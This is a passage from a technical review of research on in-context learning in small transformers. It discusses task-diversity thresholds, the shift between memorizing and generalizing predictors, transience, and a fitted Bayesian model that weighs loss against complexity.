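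$$\Delta=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{16\,d}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(f_i-g_i)^2\Big],$$

where $f_i$ is the network's prediction for the $i$-th output and $g_i$ is the reference predictor's. They computed this separately for pretraining tasks and new tasks.

Up to about $2^6$ pretraining tasks, the network's error on those tasks stayed close to the memorizing predictor's, and it did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. With more pretraining tasks, its error moved toward that of ridge regression on both kinds of task. It then did far better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks but worse on the pretraining tasks. Its training loss came only from the pretraining tasks, so this worse performance shows that it had not fully minimized that loss.

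Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network simply needed more training by keeping $T$ fixed and doubling the batch size twice, so that the network saw more prompts from each task. Between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks, the extra prompts moved its predictions away from ridge regression, as expected. From $2^{15}$ tasks on, they moved its predictions closer to ridge regression, even on the pretraining tasks. The task-diversity threshold is the point between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks where the direction changes. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

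The training data contained enough information to identify the tasks precisely. With $2^{15}$ tasks, each task appeared in about 3,900 prompts even at the smallest batch size. Those prompts contained more than 60,000 examples, enough to determine each of the task's weights to within about 0.002.

Raventós and colleagues also tested networks on new tasks that lay between two pretraining tasks. At the midpoint, a network trained on $2^5$ tasks did about as badly as the memorizing predictor. One trained on $2^{10}$ tasks did better but fell short of ridge regression, and one trained on $2^{15}$ matched ridge regression.

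A smaller network, with 4 layers and vectors of length 64, had a threshold of about $2^{11.5}$ tasks, and training it on a billion prompts did not change this. Below the threshold, its distance from ridge regression fell and then rose as its predictions moved closer to those of the memorizing predictor. Up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the step at which the distance was smallest grew roughly as $T^{0.47}$, where $T$ is the number of tasks. By that rule, the distance with $2^{12}$ tasks should have started rising after only about twice as many steps as with $2^{10}$. Instead, it kept falling until training ended at 2 million steps.

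This is evidence that the high-diversity networks were not just slower to memorize, but it isn't conclusive. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their training runs were finite and that the learning rate decayed, which could by itself keep a network from changing late in training. Their claim that the change would become perfectly sharp with unlimited prompts per task is an extrapolation. The next section discusses whether the threshold is permanent.

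They found a further sign of two distinct solutions by averaging the weights of pairs of small networks. When one network had trained on at least about $2^{13}$ tasks and the other on an unlimited number, the averaged network had nearly the same training loss as the originals. When the first network had trained on fewer tasks, averaging raised the loss a lot.

### Dimension, regularization and model size

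When Raventós and colleagues varied the dimension $d$, they used a larger network with 12 layers and raised the noise variance in proportion to $d$. The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 dimensions, $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, so it doubled each time the dimension did, whereas the number of stored tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension. At $2^{20}$ tasks, the network's distance from ridge regression hardly depended on $d$, although the memorizing predictor's distance grew with $d$. The network's approach to ridge regression was therefore not simply a result of its pretraining tasks approximating the Gaussian well.

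Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate, so a lower threshold isn't always an improvement. In the small network, adding layers or lengthening the hidden vectors raised the threshold. In the base network, lengthening the vectors had no effect on it. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the base network already has enough capacity that adding more no longer changes the threshold.

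### The dispute over "non-Bayesian"

They call this behaviour non-Bayesian in their title, meaning that the network departs from the Bayes-optimal predictor for the pretraining tasks. They also say that ridge regression is the Bayesian estimator for a Gaussian prior. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) do not dispute the measurements, but they respond to the label in a footnote in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They write that retrieving a pretraining task and inferring a new one are both Bayesian inference, with a prior that depends on the pretraining tasks only in the first case.

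Calling the behaviour non-Bayesian assumes a prior fixed in advance, namely the distribution of tasks in pretraining. Under that prior, the Bayesian explanation predicts that the network will follow the memorizing predictor, but above the threshold it does not. This is puzzling because a network that fully minimized its loss would have followed that predictor. Raventós and colleagues suggest that some implicit regularization in training prevents this.

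Calling the behaviour Bayesian under a Gaussian prior requires explaining where that prior came from, since the network saw only a finite sample of tasks and never the Gaussian itself. A learner could estimate the Gaussian from that sample, because its mean and covariance have only 44 free parameters in eight dimensions. But the network must then have generalized from its tasks to the distribution behind them, which its pretraining loss did not reward. The Bayesian claim is much less informative if the prior can be chosen after seeing the outputs.

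Raventós and colleagues' experiment with Laplace tasks somewhat supports the reply. A network trained on more tasks than the threshold approached the optimal predictor for the Laplace prior, which a built-in preference for ridge regression would not explain.

The intermediate prior described earlier, which replaces each stored task with a narrow Gaussian as if the network remembered its tasks imprecisely, does not explain the network's performance at moderate task diversity. Raventós and colleagues chose the width of those Gaussians to give the best possible performance on new tasks, and the network still did better.

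A prior that gave half its weight to the stored tasks and half to the full Gaussian would not fit the network's behaviour either. On a prompt from one of $2^{15}$ stored tasks, 16 examples would typically favour the stored tasks over the Gaussian by a factor of roughly a hundred. By the end of the prompt, this predictor would be close to the memorizing answer, while the network stayed near ridge regression. Describing the network as Bayesian here requires a prior that gives almost no special weight to the tasks it was trained on.

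### Mixtures of function families

Panwar and colleagues tested the Bayesian explanation on problems where each prompt comes from one of several families of functions. They mostly used 12-layer networks with hidden vectors of length 256. For the mixture of two Gaussian families described earlier, they also recovered the weight vector implied by the network's answers by collecting its predictions at 20 inputs after the same examples and solving for the weights. These weights were almost identical to the exact posterior mean at every prompt length. Comparing weights is a stricter test than comparing average errors, because two predictors can make errors of the same size in different directions.

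They also trained networks on mixtures of function families, including sparse linear functions, neural networks and decision trees. On each family, the network did about as well as one trained on that family alone. For several of these mixtures, the exact posterior mean is impractical to compute, so strong performance is only indirect evidence that the network is Bayes-optimal.

In another experiment, Panwar and colleagues tested whether in-context learning favours simple functions for reasons unrelated to the pretraining tasks. They used sums of sine and cosine waves with frequencies up to 10, and measured which frequencies appeared in the network's predictions over a range of inputs. When every pretraining function could use all the frequencies, the network showed no preference among them after two examples. When pretraining mixed families with different maximum frequencies, low frequencies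 occurred in more functions, and the network favoured them in short prompts. With enough examples, it recovered the correct frequencies. Pretraining weighted toward high frequencies produced the opposite preference. The network's bias in context therefore followed its pretraining distribution, as expected if that bias acts like a prior.

The agreement broke down when Panwar and colleagues tested families absent from pretraining. They used ten input variables, which have 55 products of degree two, such as $x_1x_2$ or $x_3^2$. The functions in each family could use only ten of these products, so about 29 billion families are possible. Pretraining used between 10 and 5,000 of them. The functions had Gaussian coefficients and no noise.

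The networks did badly on new families when they were pretrained on only a few. As the number of pretraining families rose, performance on new families approached that of least squares with all 55 products, and then that of the Lasso, which uses the fact that only ten products matter. Performance on the pretraining families got worse until it was the same as on new ones.

The loss of accuracy on old families departs more clearly from the Bayes-optimal predictor for pretraining. Without noise, 11 examples almost surely rule out every pretraining family except the right one, so that predictor would make no further errors on old families, however many there were. Pretraining doesn't define a correct answer for new families, as in Garg and colleagues' noiseless experiment. Panwar and colleagues therefore used another transformer, trained on families drawn from the full range, as a stand-in for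 the Bayes-optimal predictor on that range.

They then returned to the noisy linear test bed and followed networks through training. The outcome depended on the number of tasks:

| Pretraining tasks | Performance on new tasks during training |
|---|---|
| $2^1$ to $2^3$ | Never good |
| $2^4$ to $2^6$ | Some improvement, which lasts |
| $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ | Reaches the level of ridge regression, then gets worse |
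| $2^{12}$ or more | Reaches the level of ridge regression and stays there |

With $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ tasks, the final network lay between the memorizing predictor and ridge regression. Panwar and colleagues call the decline "forgetting" and found that it grew with the number of dimensions. Their upper limit of $2^{11}$ tasks may differ from the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, who looked at which way extra training moves a network rather than where it ends up.

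### In-context learning that fades

The rise and later loss of the generalizing predictor is called transience. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in image classification. The experiments used Omniglot, which contains 20 images of each of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each prompt had eight labelled images and one unlabelled query image, and three of the labelled images showed the same character as the query.

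Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could answer correctly either by copying the label from the prompt or by learning all the labels and ignoring the prompt. Singh and colleagues used two kinds of prompt to test which strategy a network used. In the first, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters, so the network could find the right answer only in the prompt. The second contained no image of the query's character, so the network needed a label stored in its weights to answer correctly.

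Their standard network had 12 layers and hidden vectors of length 64, and most runs lasted up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the randomly labelled prompts rose and then declined, while accuracy on the prompts without a matching character slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout. Chan and colleagues (2022) had used the same design but stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked.

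In this report's terms, the labelling rule is the task, and pretraining contained only one. A Bayesian who knew this rule would have nothing to learn from the examples. Surprisingly, in-context learning appeared anyway, presumably because learning to find a matching image is easier than learning 1,600 labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that it later faded because attention puts some weight on images that don't match, so copying a label from the context can never be quite as accurate as recalling a well-learned one.

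Several changes affected the timing:

- Increasing the number of characters, which they did by rotating and flipping images, gave a higher peak and a slower decline.
- Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed the peak and slowed the decline. With an extreme imbalance, in-context learning never appeared.
- Depth had no consistent effect.
- A penalty on the size of the weights seemed to stop the decline for as long as they trained, provided it wasn't too strong.

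With the penalty, the network learned few or no labels. Applying the penalty only to the attention layers did not prevent the decline, but applying it to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder made the decline smaller. Since other work locates stored facts in feed-forward layers, Singh and colleagues read this as evidence that the two strategies compete for the network's resources.

Wider networks also lost in-context learning more slowly. To find out why, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that allowed only one of the strategies. Greater width consistently helped networks store labels but not copy them from the prompt. The researchers concluded that greater width had reduced the competition between the strategies rather than improved in-context learning itself.

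The experiments used small networks and artificial prompts. In-context learning also rose and then faded when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, but the task was still to match labels. Because they did not train language models, their results don't show that in-context learning fades in them.

### Four strategies for Markov chains

A Markov chain produces a sequence of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states from a fixed set of chains, each with ten possible states. The number of chains, which corresponds to $T$, ranged from $2^2$ to $2^{11}$. They tested the transformers on the training chains and on new ones.

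Park and colleagues describe the networks' behaviour with four strategies, which differ in two respects. Unigram strategies use only how often each state occurs, while bigram strategies use how often each state follows another. Retrieval strategies use these counts to weight the stored chains, whereas inference strategies predict from the counts directly. For bigram inference, the probability that state $j$ follows state $i$ is

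$$\frac{1+c_{ij}}{r+c_i},$$

where $c_{ij}$ counts the transitions from $i$ to $j$, $c_i$ counts all transitions out of $i$, and $r$ is the number of states.

For example, suppose a model has stored two equally probable two-state chains. One changes state with probability 0.9 at every step, and the other with probability 0.2. After the sequence ABABABABA, the four strategies give different predictions for the next state.

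| Strategy | Probability of B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | 0.55 | Both chains visit A and B equally often, so they get equal weight |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.90 | Eight changes in a row leave almost no weight on the second chain |
| Unigram inference | 0.44 | Four of the nine states are B |
| Bigram inference | 0.83 | B followed A all four times, so the formula gives 5/6 |

Bigram retrieval is the memorizing predictor for this problem, and bigram inference is the Bayes-optimal predictor when all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. The footnote about two priors therefore fits these two strategies well. It fits the unigram strategies less well because they ignore the order of the states, which matters for any Markov chain, and a change of prior alone cannot justify ignoring it.

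Park and colleagues shuffled the states in a sequence to find out which strategy a network followed. Shuffling preserves the frequencies of the states but destroys the transitions between them, so it should affect only a network that uses bigrams. They also checked whether a network's predictions for a new chain were closer to the training chains than to an equally large random set of chains. They used both tests to divide the combinations of task number and training time into four regions, one per strategy.

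They then modelled each network's output as a weighted average of the four strategies' predictions, with weights fitted on sequences from the training chains. These averages matched the networks' outputs almost perfectly. With $2^6$ chains, the network went from unigram inference to bigram inference, and after about 1,000 steps it gradually moved to bigram retrieval. The fitted weights also predicted the rise and later fall in performance on new chains. The loss on the training chains declined smoothly throughout, so the changes in strategy could not be seen from that loss alone.

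Park and colleagues explain transience as a competition between strategies, each of which gains influence if it lowers the training loss. Bigram retrieval does best on the training chains but takes longer to learn than bigram inference, so bigram inference dominates for a while. Consistent with this, the researchers could reconstruct the training chains from the network's feed-forward layers once it used retrieval, but not while it relied on bigram inference. Their account does not predict how long each strategy takes to learn.

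Making the problem easier to memorize strengthened retrieval. With only two states per chain, bigram inference almost never appeared, even with $2^{11}$ chains. Making the hidden vectors four times as long raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference from $2^6$ to $2^{10}$.

This effect of width is the opposite of what Singh and colleagues saw, but it resembles the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network. Extra capacity gives a network more room to store tasks and may also let stored tasks coexist with in-context learning. Which effect matters more seems to depend on the problem. Regularization had a more consistent effect, favouring the generalizing solution in both the regression and the image experiments.

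### When generalization comes late

In other experiments, networks memorize first and generalize later, a pattern known as grokking. Qchohi and Rossi (2026) studied grokking in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, using arithmetic modulo a number $p$. Each task is a pair $(a,b)$, and each example consists of $x$, $y$ and the remainder when $ax+by$ is divided by $p$. The network had to work out the task from up to 32 examples. It had 6 layers and vectors of length 512, and they trained it with weight decay.

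Pretraining used between 32 and 512 tasks and between 30% and 80% of the possible inputs. The networks solved new tasks on familiar inputs once pretraining contained 256 tasks. Solving new tasks on new inputs was harder and required both many pretraining tasks and a suitable share of the inputs.

Qchohi and Rossi wanted to know how the network's uncertainty changes as it begins to generalize. They approximated a posterior distribution over the network's own weights, sampled several networks from it, and measured how much these disagreed:

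$$\text{epistemic uncertainty}=H(\text{average prediction})-\text{average of }H(\text{each prediction}),$$

where $H$ is entropy. If half the sampled networks are sure that the answer is 3 and half that it is 5, the epistemic uncertainty is one bit. If every network gives 3 and 5 equal probability, the epistemic uncertainty is zero, though the answer is just as unclear.

Epistemic uncertainty was estimated with two approximations. One learns a Gaussian distribution over all the weights during training, and the other adds a Gaussian over the last layer's weights afterward. With both, uncertainty was high for few tasks and dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks. During training, it peaked before accuracy had risen and collapsed around the time the network began to generalize. High uncertainty is a possible warning sign that a network has not generalized, and an experimenter could compute it without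 knowing the correct answers. Low uncertainty probably doesn't guarantee every kind of generalization, since success on new tasks with new inputs was still patchy at 256 tasks.

To explain the delay, they analyzed a much simpler case, a single linear regression with $M$ training examples and $d$ weights, with no tasks or prompts. The uncertainty on new data peaks later than the uncertainty on training data. With $\gamma=d/M<1$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\tau^2$, the delay late in training is approximately

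$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt\gamma}}{\frac{M}{\sigma^2}(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2+\frac{1}{\tau^2}}.$$

The delay comes from the directions in which the training inputs vary least. Errors in these directions hardly affect the training loss, so training corrects them slowly, but they fully affect the loss on new data. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the training loss becomes flatter in these directions. With a wide prior and a fixed number of examples, raising $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 0.81 makes the delay about 80 times longer. The same delay separates the rise in training accuracy from the rise in test accuracy.

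Here, "Bayesian" refers to a posterior over network weights given the training data, whereas the Bayesian explanation of in-context learning uses a posterior over tasks given a prompt. A fall in this uncertainty shows that the sampled networks have come to agree, but they could agree on either the memorizing predictor or the generalizing one.

Unlike the networks in the regression experiments, the arithmetic networks also had a limited set of training inputs, so they could overfit to particular inputs. Raventós and colleagues drew fresh inputs for every prompt. The late generalization therefore does not contradict the transience seen elsewhere.

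### What a match in behaviour can show

Most of the evidence in these experiments comes from comparing outputs, which can distinguish two predictors only on prompts where the predictors disagree. Suppose, as before, that the stored slopes are 0.5 and 1.5 and the noise variance is 0.25. A prompt has 100 examples, all with input 1, and their noise averages to zero. If the true slope is 0.5, the memorizing predictor estimates 0.500 and ridge regression estimates 0.499. If the true slope is 0.9, the estimates are 0.500 and 0.898. Long prompts from the stored tasks would barely distinguish the two predictors, however many were tested, but a single prompt from the new task could show which one the network matches more closely.

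This is why Singh and colleagues had to relabel their images. It also makes the results of Raventós and colleagues just above the threshold more informative than a match with ridge regression at very high task diversity. At that diversity, the memorizing predictor also gets closer to ridge regression.

Comparing a network with both predictors at once can show whether it blends their answers or switches between them. Suppose that the predictors' answers differ by 1 on every prompt. A network that always answers halfway between them has a mean squared distance of 0.25 from each, while a network that follows each predictor on half the prompts has a mean squared distance of 0.5 from each. The close fit that Park and colleagues obtained with fixed weights suggests blending, at least on sequences from the training chains.

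Even a close match between a transformer and a predictor shows only that they agree on the kind of prompts tested. Raventós and colleagues drew their test inputs from the same distribution as their training inputs. Garg and colleagues' transformer also matched least squares on such inputs, but failed when the inputs were three times as large. If two predictors agree on every prompt in a test, the results are equally probable under both, and more prompts of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

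## A fitted Bayesian model of which strategy a network adopts

Comparing outputs can show whether a network resembles the memorizing or the generalizing predictor, but not why, or why the resemblance changes during training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation specific enough to fit to data. It treats pretraining as a slow Bayesian comparison of the two predictors. It models the network's output at each point in training as an average of the two predictors' answers, weighted by how well each predictor explains the training data and how simple it is.

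The approach comes from rational analysis, a framework that John R. Anderson introduced in cognitive science. A rational analysis explains a learner's behaviour as the best adaptation to its environment, given its goal and the limits on its computation. For a neural network, the environment is the training data, the goal is a low training loss, and the limits come from the architecture and the optimizer. Without these limits, the best adaptation would always be the memorizing predictor, because it has the lowest expected loss on the pretraining tasks.

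### Three settings and a relative distance

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers, with hidden vectors of length 64 and one attention head per layer, on three kinds of problem. For each kind, they drew a fixed set of $T$ tasks and trained only on those, with $T$ ranging over powers of two from 4 to 4,096. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps.

In the first setting, a task is an urn with a fixed mix of coloured balls, and a prompt is a series of draws from it. The network predicts the colour of the next ball. If all mixes are equally probable beforehand, the Bayes-optimal prediction for a colour is

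$$\frac{\text{count of that colour}+1}{\text{balls seen}+\text{number of colours}}.$$

This is the generalizing predictor. The memorizing predictor averages over the stored urns, weighting each by the probability that it would have produced the draws. Suppose two urns are stored, one with 60% red, 30% blue and 10% green balls, and the other with 10% red, 30% blue and 60% green. After the draws red, red, blue, the memorizing predictor puts 97% of its weight on the first urn and gives red a probability of 0.59. The generalizing predictor gives red $3/6=0.50$.

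The second setting is the linear-regression test bed, with noise variance $d/256$. In eight dimensions, this is an eighth of the variance that Raventós and colleagues used.

The third is a simplified version of the image-labelling problem of Singh and colleagues. A prompt lists items, which are random vectors, with binary labels and ends with an unlabelled query, a noisy copy of one of the listed items. $T$ is the number of item-label pairs in pretraining, so one prompt contains many "tasks". The memorizing predictor compares the query with every stored item and ignores the rest of the prompt. The generalizing predictor compares the query with the items in the prompt and copies the labels of those that match best.

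To place a network $f$ between the generalizing predictor $G$ and the memorizing predictor $M$, Wurgaft and colleagues define

$$\text{relative distance}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\delta(f,G)-\delta(f,M)}{\delta(G,M)}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the mean squared difference between predictions in regression and a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the other settings. The result is 0 for a network identical to the generalizing predictor and 1 for one identical to the memorizing predictor.

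Each predictor's answers to all the test prompts can be treated as a single point. With squared differences, the relative distance is how far along the line from $G$ to $M$ the network's point falls when projected onto it, as a fraction of the distance between $G$ and $M$. If each of the network's answers lies 30% of the way from the generalizing to the memorizing answer, the relative distance is 0.3.

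The projection discards how far the network lies from the line. In the earlier example where the two predictors differ by 1 on every prompt, a network that always answers halfway between them and a network that follows each predictor on half the prompts both have a relative distance of 0.5. A model of the network's behaviour therefore also has to match its individual predictions.

### Building the model

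Write $\pi$ for the weight on the memorizing predictor. The model of the network's output is

$$f=\pi M+(1-\pi)G,\qquad \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps. The loss gap $\Delta L$ is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the pretraining tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. The complexity gap $\Delta K$ measures how much more complex the memorizing predictor is. The right-hand side has the usual form of Bayesian log-odds, with evidence from the data first and the prior second.

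The evidence term depends on the assumption that networks learn less efficiently than an ideal Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian would multiply the odds after each training sequence by the ratio of the probabilities that the two predictors gave it, so the log-odds would grow in proportion to $N$. The gap between a network's loss and its final value usually shrinks more slowly, as a power law proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. Wurgaft and colleagues use the same power law to discount the evidence, weighting step $n$ by $n^{-\alpha}$. Summing these weights over $N$ steps gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, and $\gamma$ absorbs the constants. With $\alpha=0.5$, step 10,000 counts for a hundredth as much as the first step.

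The fitted model's functional form is more a reasonable guess than a derived result. In the derivation, $\gamma$ contains a predictor's average loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with $T$, but the fitted model uses a single $\gamma$ for both predictors and every $T$.

The complexity term expresses a simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to prefer simple functions. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the prior probability of learning a predictor is proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, where $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The complexity gap is then

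$$\Delta K=\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they estimate it by compression. For each predictor, they bundle the cleaned Python code with any stored arrays it needs, run four standard compression programs on the bundle, and take the smallest result. The generalizing predictor needs only short code, while the memorizing predictor also needs a table of all the pretraining tasks, which grows with $T$.

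The exponent $\beta$ allows for the difference between a program's length and its complexity when implemented in a transformer. Its value can greatly change the prior odds. For example, a table of 4,096 tasks with eight 32-bit numbers each contains about a million bits. If the table can be compressed only a little, the prior odds against memorizing would be about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ to 1 with $\beta=1$, and about $2^{1{,}000}$ to 1 with $\beta=0.5$.

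The gaps $\Delta L$ and $K_M-K_G$ come from the predictors, so only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have to be fitted to the network's behaviour.

### A worked example of transience

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=1$, the loss gap is 0.02 and the complexity gap is 4. The log-odds are then $0.02\sqrt N-4$. The last column of the table applies the resulting weights to the urn prompt above.

| Training steps | Evidence for memorizing | Log-odds | Memorizing weight | Probability of red |
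|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 90,000 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Early on, the complexity gap dominates and the output is close to that of the generalizing predictor. The memorizing predictor fits the training data slightly better, and this small advantage accumulates until it outweighs the prior. That is the model's explanation of transience. In general, the two weights are equal after

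$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

steps. Doubling the complexity gap to 8 quadruples the crossover time to 160,000 steps, because the exponent is 2 when $\alpha=0.5$. Halving the loss gap would have the same effect.

Raising $T$ delays the crossover because it lengthens the table of tasks, which widens the complexity gap, and makes the two predictors' answers more alike, which narrows the loss gap. With enough tasks, the crossover would come after the end of any practical training run, so the experimenter sees what looks like a threshold. The model explains both the task-diversity threshold and transience by one trade-off between loss and complexity.

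### How well the model fits

Wurgaft and colleagues organized their results into 72 maps. Each map covers one combination of setting, dimension, prompt length and network width, and shows the network's behaviour across 11 values of $T$ and many points in training. They fitted the model's three parameters on 80% of the combinations of $T$ and $N$, minimizing the difference between its predictions and the transformers', and kept the rest for validation.

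The match was close in every setting:

| Setting | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of $\pi$ with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

In regression, the correlations in the last column are nearly a consequence of the fit, even though the fit did not use the relative distance. The weight that minimizes the squared difference between a network and a blend of $M$ and $G$ is exactly the projection that the relative distance measures. The evidence for the model is that three parameters give roughly the right weight for hundreds of combinations of $T$ and $N$. When Park and colleagues modelled their Markov-chain networks as weighted averages of strategies, they fitted the weights separately for each combination, which could take more than 900 parameters on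 one of these maps.

The three parameters are specific to each map. The fitted $\beta$ falls exponentially with network width, which corresponds to a weaker penalty on complexity and more memorization. This is consistent with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found after enlarging their small network. To predict how a network of a new width would behave, one would first have to extrapolate $\beta$ from other widths.

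Removing any of the parameters made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, the model penalized complexity far too heavily. Without $\alpha$, every training step counted equally, and the model moved to the memorizing predictor much too early.

A rough calculation for the base network of Raventós and colleagues shows why the discount on evidence matters so much. Storing $2^{15}$ tasks with eight weights each, at 8 bits per weight, takes about 2 million bits. As estimated earlier, a full prompt from a stored task favours the stored tasks over the Gaussian by a factor of roughly a hundred, so knowing the tasks saves about 7 bits per prompt. An ideal learner that preferred short programs but did not discount evidence would therefore switch to memorizing after about 300,000 prompts, or 1,200 training steps. The actual network stayed close to ridge regression for 500,000 steps. A preference for simplicity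 explains why the network generalizes first, but it keeps generalizing for so long because it learns slowly, and the Bayesian model fits the rate of learning without explaining it.

### New predictions

The formula also predicts that, at fixed $T$, the relative distance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$. In the urn experiments, S-shaped curves fit the relative distance closely, even at high task diversity, where it rose only slowly.

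A second prediction is that small changes in $T$ or $N$ should have large effects on behaviour near the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this by calculating second derivatives of the S-shaped curves they had already fitted. But such curves always change fastest in the middle, so this test adds little to the first.

The third, more demanding prediction is that the time to transience $N^*$ grows faster than linearly with $T$. To test it, Wurgaft and colleagues trained urn networks with a gradually decreasing learning rate, for up to 2 million steps with 256 tasks and up to 10 million with 512. The crossover times did grow faster than linearly and mostly agreed with the model, although the last two observed points departed from it as progress toward memorization slowed.

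### Whether the threshold is permanent

Raventós and colleagues expected networks above the task-diversity threshold to keep the generalizing solution even with unlimited data per task. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, the distance to ridge regression fell throughout the 100,000 training steps, but the distance to the memorizing predictor fell faster, so the relative distance rose.

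A two-dimensional example shows that these two observations are compatible. Suppose the generalizing predictor is at $(0,0)$, the memorizing predictor is at $(1,0)$, and a network moves from $(0.1,0.5)$ to $(0.2,0.1)$ during training. Its squared distance falls from 0.26 to 0.05 for the generalizing predictor and from 1.06 to 0.65 for the memorizing predictor, while its relative distance rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Most of the movement removes errors unrelated to the choice between the two predictors, which hides a slow drift toward memorization.

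A falling distance to ridge regression is weak evidence that the generalizing solution is permanent. In a run with 64 tasks, the distance fell and then began to grow. Wurgaft and colleagues think the same would probably happen in networks trained on more tasks, though perhaps only after very long training.

Their experiment does not show whether the networks that Raventós and colleagues placed above the threshold would eventually return to memorization. Those networks had trained on thousands of tasks, whereas a network trained on 256 or 512 tasks should eventually memorize according to both studies. The thresholds in the two studies may differ because the set-ups used different noise and architectures, but neither group observed a late return to memorization well above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found.

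Wurgaft and colleagues' own runs also give a reason to doubt the extrapolation. According to the formula, $\pi$ should approach 1 whenever the memorizing predictor has a lower loss. With a constant learning rate, some networks, such as those in the urn runs with 256 tasks, levelled off well short of that. Lowering the learning rate during training brought the curves closer to the formula, but not reliably. In regression, it worked after a warm-up of 500 steps but failed after one of 5,000. In the urn setting, the curves plateaued again with longer training. If networks can stop partway, a rising relative distance does not guarantee that they will complete the change.

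Under the formula, the crossover time is finite for every finite $T$, as long as the loss gap is positive and $\alpha<1$. The crossover time approaches infinity only as the gap approaches zero, where the two predictors give the same answers. If $\alpha$ were greater than 1, the sum of the discounted evidence would have an upper limit, and the generalizing predictor could keep its lead forever. Whether that lead is permanent therefore depends on how learning slows down very late in training, where both studies have the least data.

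### Closest approach and crossover

The prediction that the time to transience grows faster than $T$ seems to conflict with a measurement by Raventós and colleagues. They found that the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew only as about $T^{0.47}$.

The two studies timed different events. The closest approach to ridge regression comes when the remaining general error is shrinking as fast as memorization is adding to the distance. The crossover comes when the network is halfway between the predictors. The fitted model has no term for general error, so it cannot predict the closest approach. It places the network on the straight line between $G$ and $M$, where the network would be closest to ridge regression at the start of training. For this reason, Wurgaft and colleagues apply the model only after a minimum amount of training, once some blend of the two predictors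 fits the network reasonably well.

Adding a simple error term to the worked example shows how far apart the closest approach to ridge regression and the crossover can be. Let the squared distance to ridge regression be $e^{-N/2000}+\pi^2$, in units where the squared distance between the predictors is 1. With a complexity gap of 4, the closest approach comes at about 10,500 steps and the crossover at 40,000. If quadrupling the number of tasks raises the complexity gap to 10 and leaves the loss gap unchanged, the time of closest approach grows only 2.8-fold, to about 29,000 steps, while the crossover time grows more than sixfold, to 250,000.

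Raventós and colleagues took the break in their growth rule above $2^{10}$ tasks as a sign that learning works differently above the threshold. The break could also mean that the drift toward memorization had become too slow to see within 2 million steps. Measuring the relative distance in those runs would help distinguish these explanations.

### Two candidates and familiar prompts

The model considers only two strategies, which Wurgaft and colleagues chose because they had seen networks resemble them. These two were enough in their three settings after early training, but would not be enough for the Markov chains of Park and colleagues, where networks also passed through strategies that ignore the order of the states. Wurgaft and colleagues expect adding strategies to be straightforward, but each one would need its own loss and complexity.

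The complexity measure failed in three classification conditions, all with 16 dimensions. With few stored items, the two predictors had almost the same loss and compressed size, so the model did not strongly favour either, even though the networks clearly memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues improved the fit by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those three conditions only, but the model still gave too little weight to memorization in some cases.

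The repair reflects a more general weakness of compressed code length, which depends on what a programming language makes easy to write. The estimate leaves out the library functions that the code calls, so inverting a matrix adds about as much length as any other single command. A transformer may need several layers to approximate the same inverse, as the constructions for Newton's method showed. Copying a label from a matching item may also take little code but be hard for a network to learn.

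Another limitation is that Wurgaft and colleagues focused their modelling on prompts from the pretraining tasks and left new tasks for later work. Prompts from new tasks would be a severe test, because $\pi$ in the formula depends on training and not on the prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure which predictor was right would also use the prompt to judge between them.

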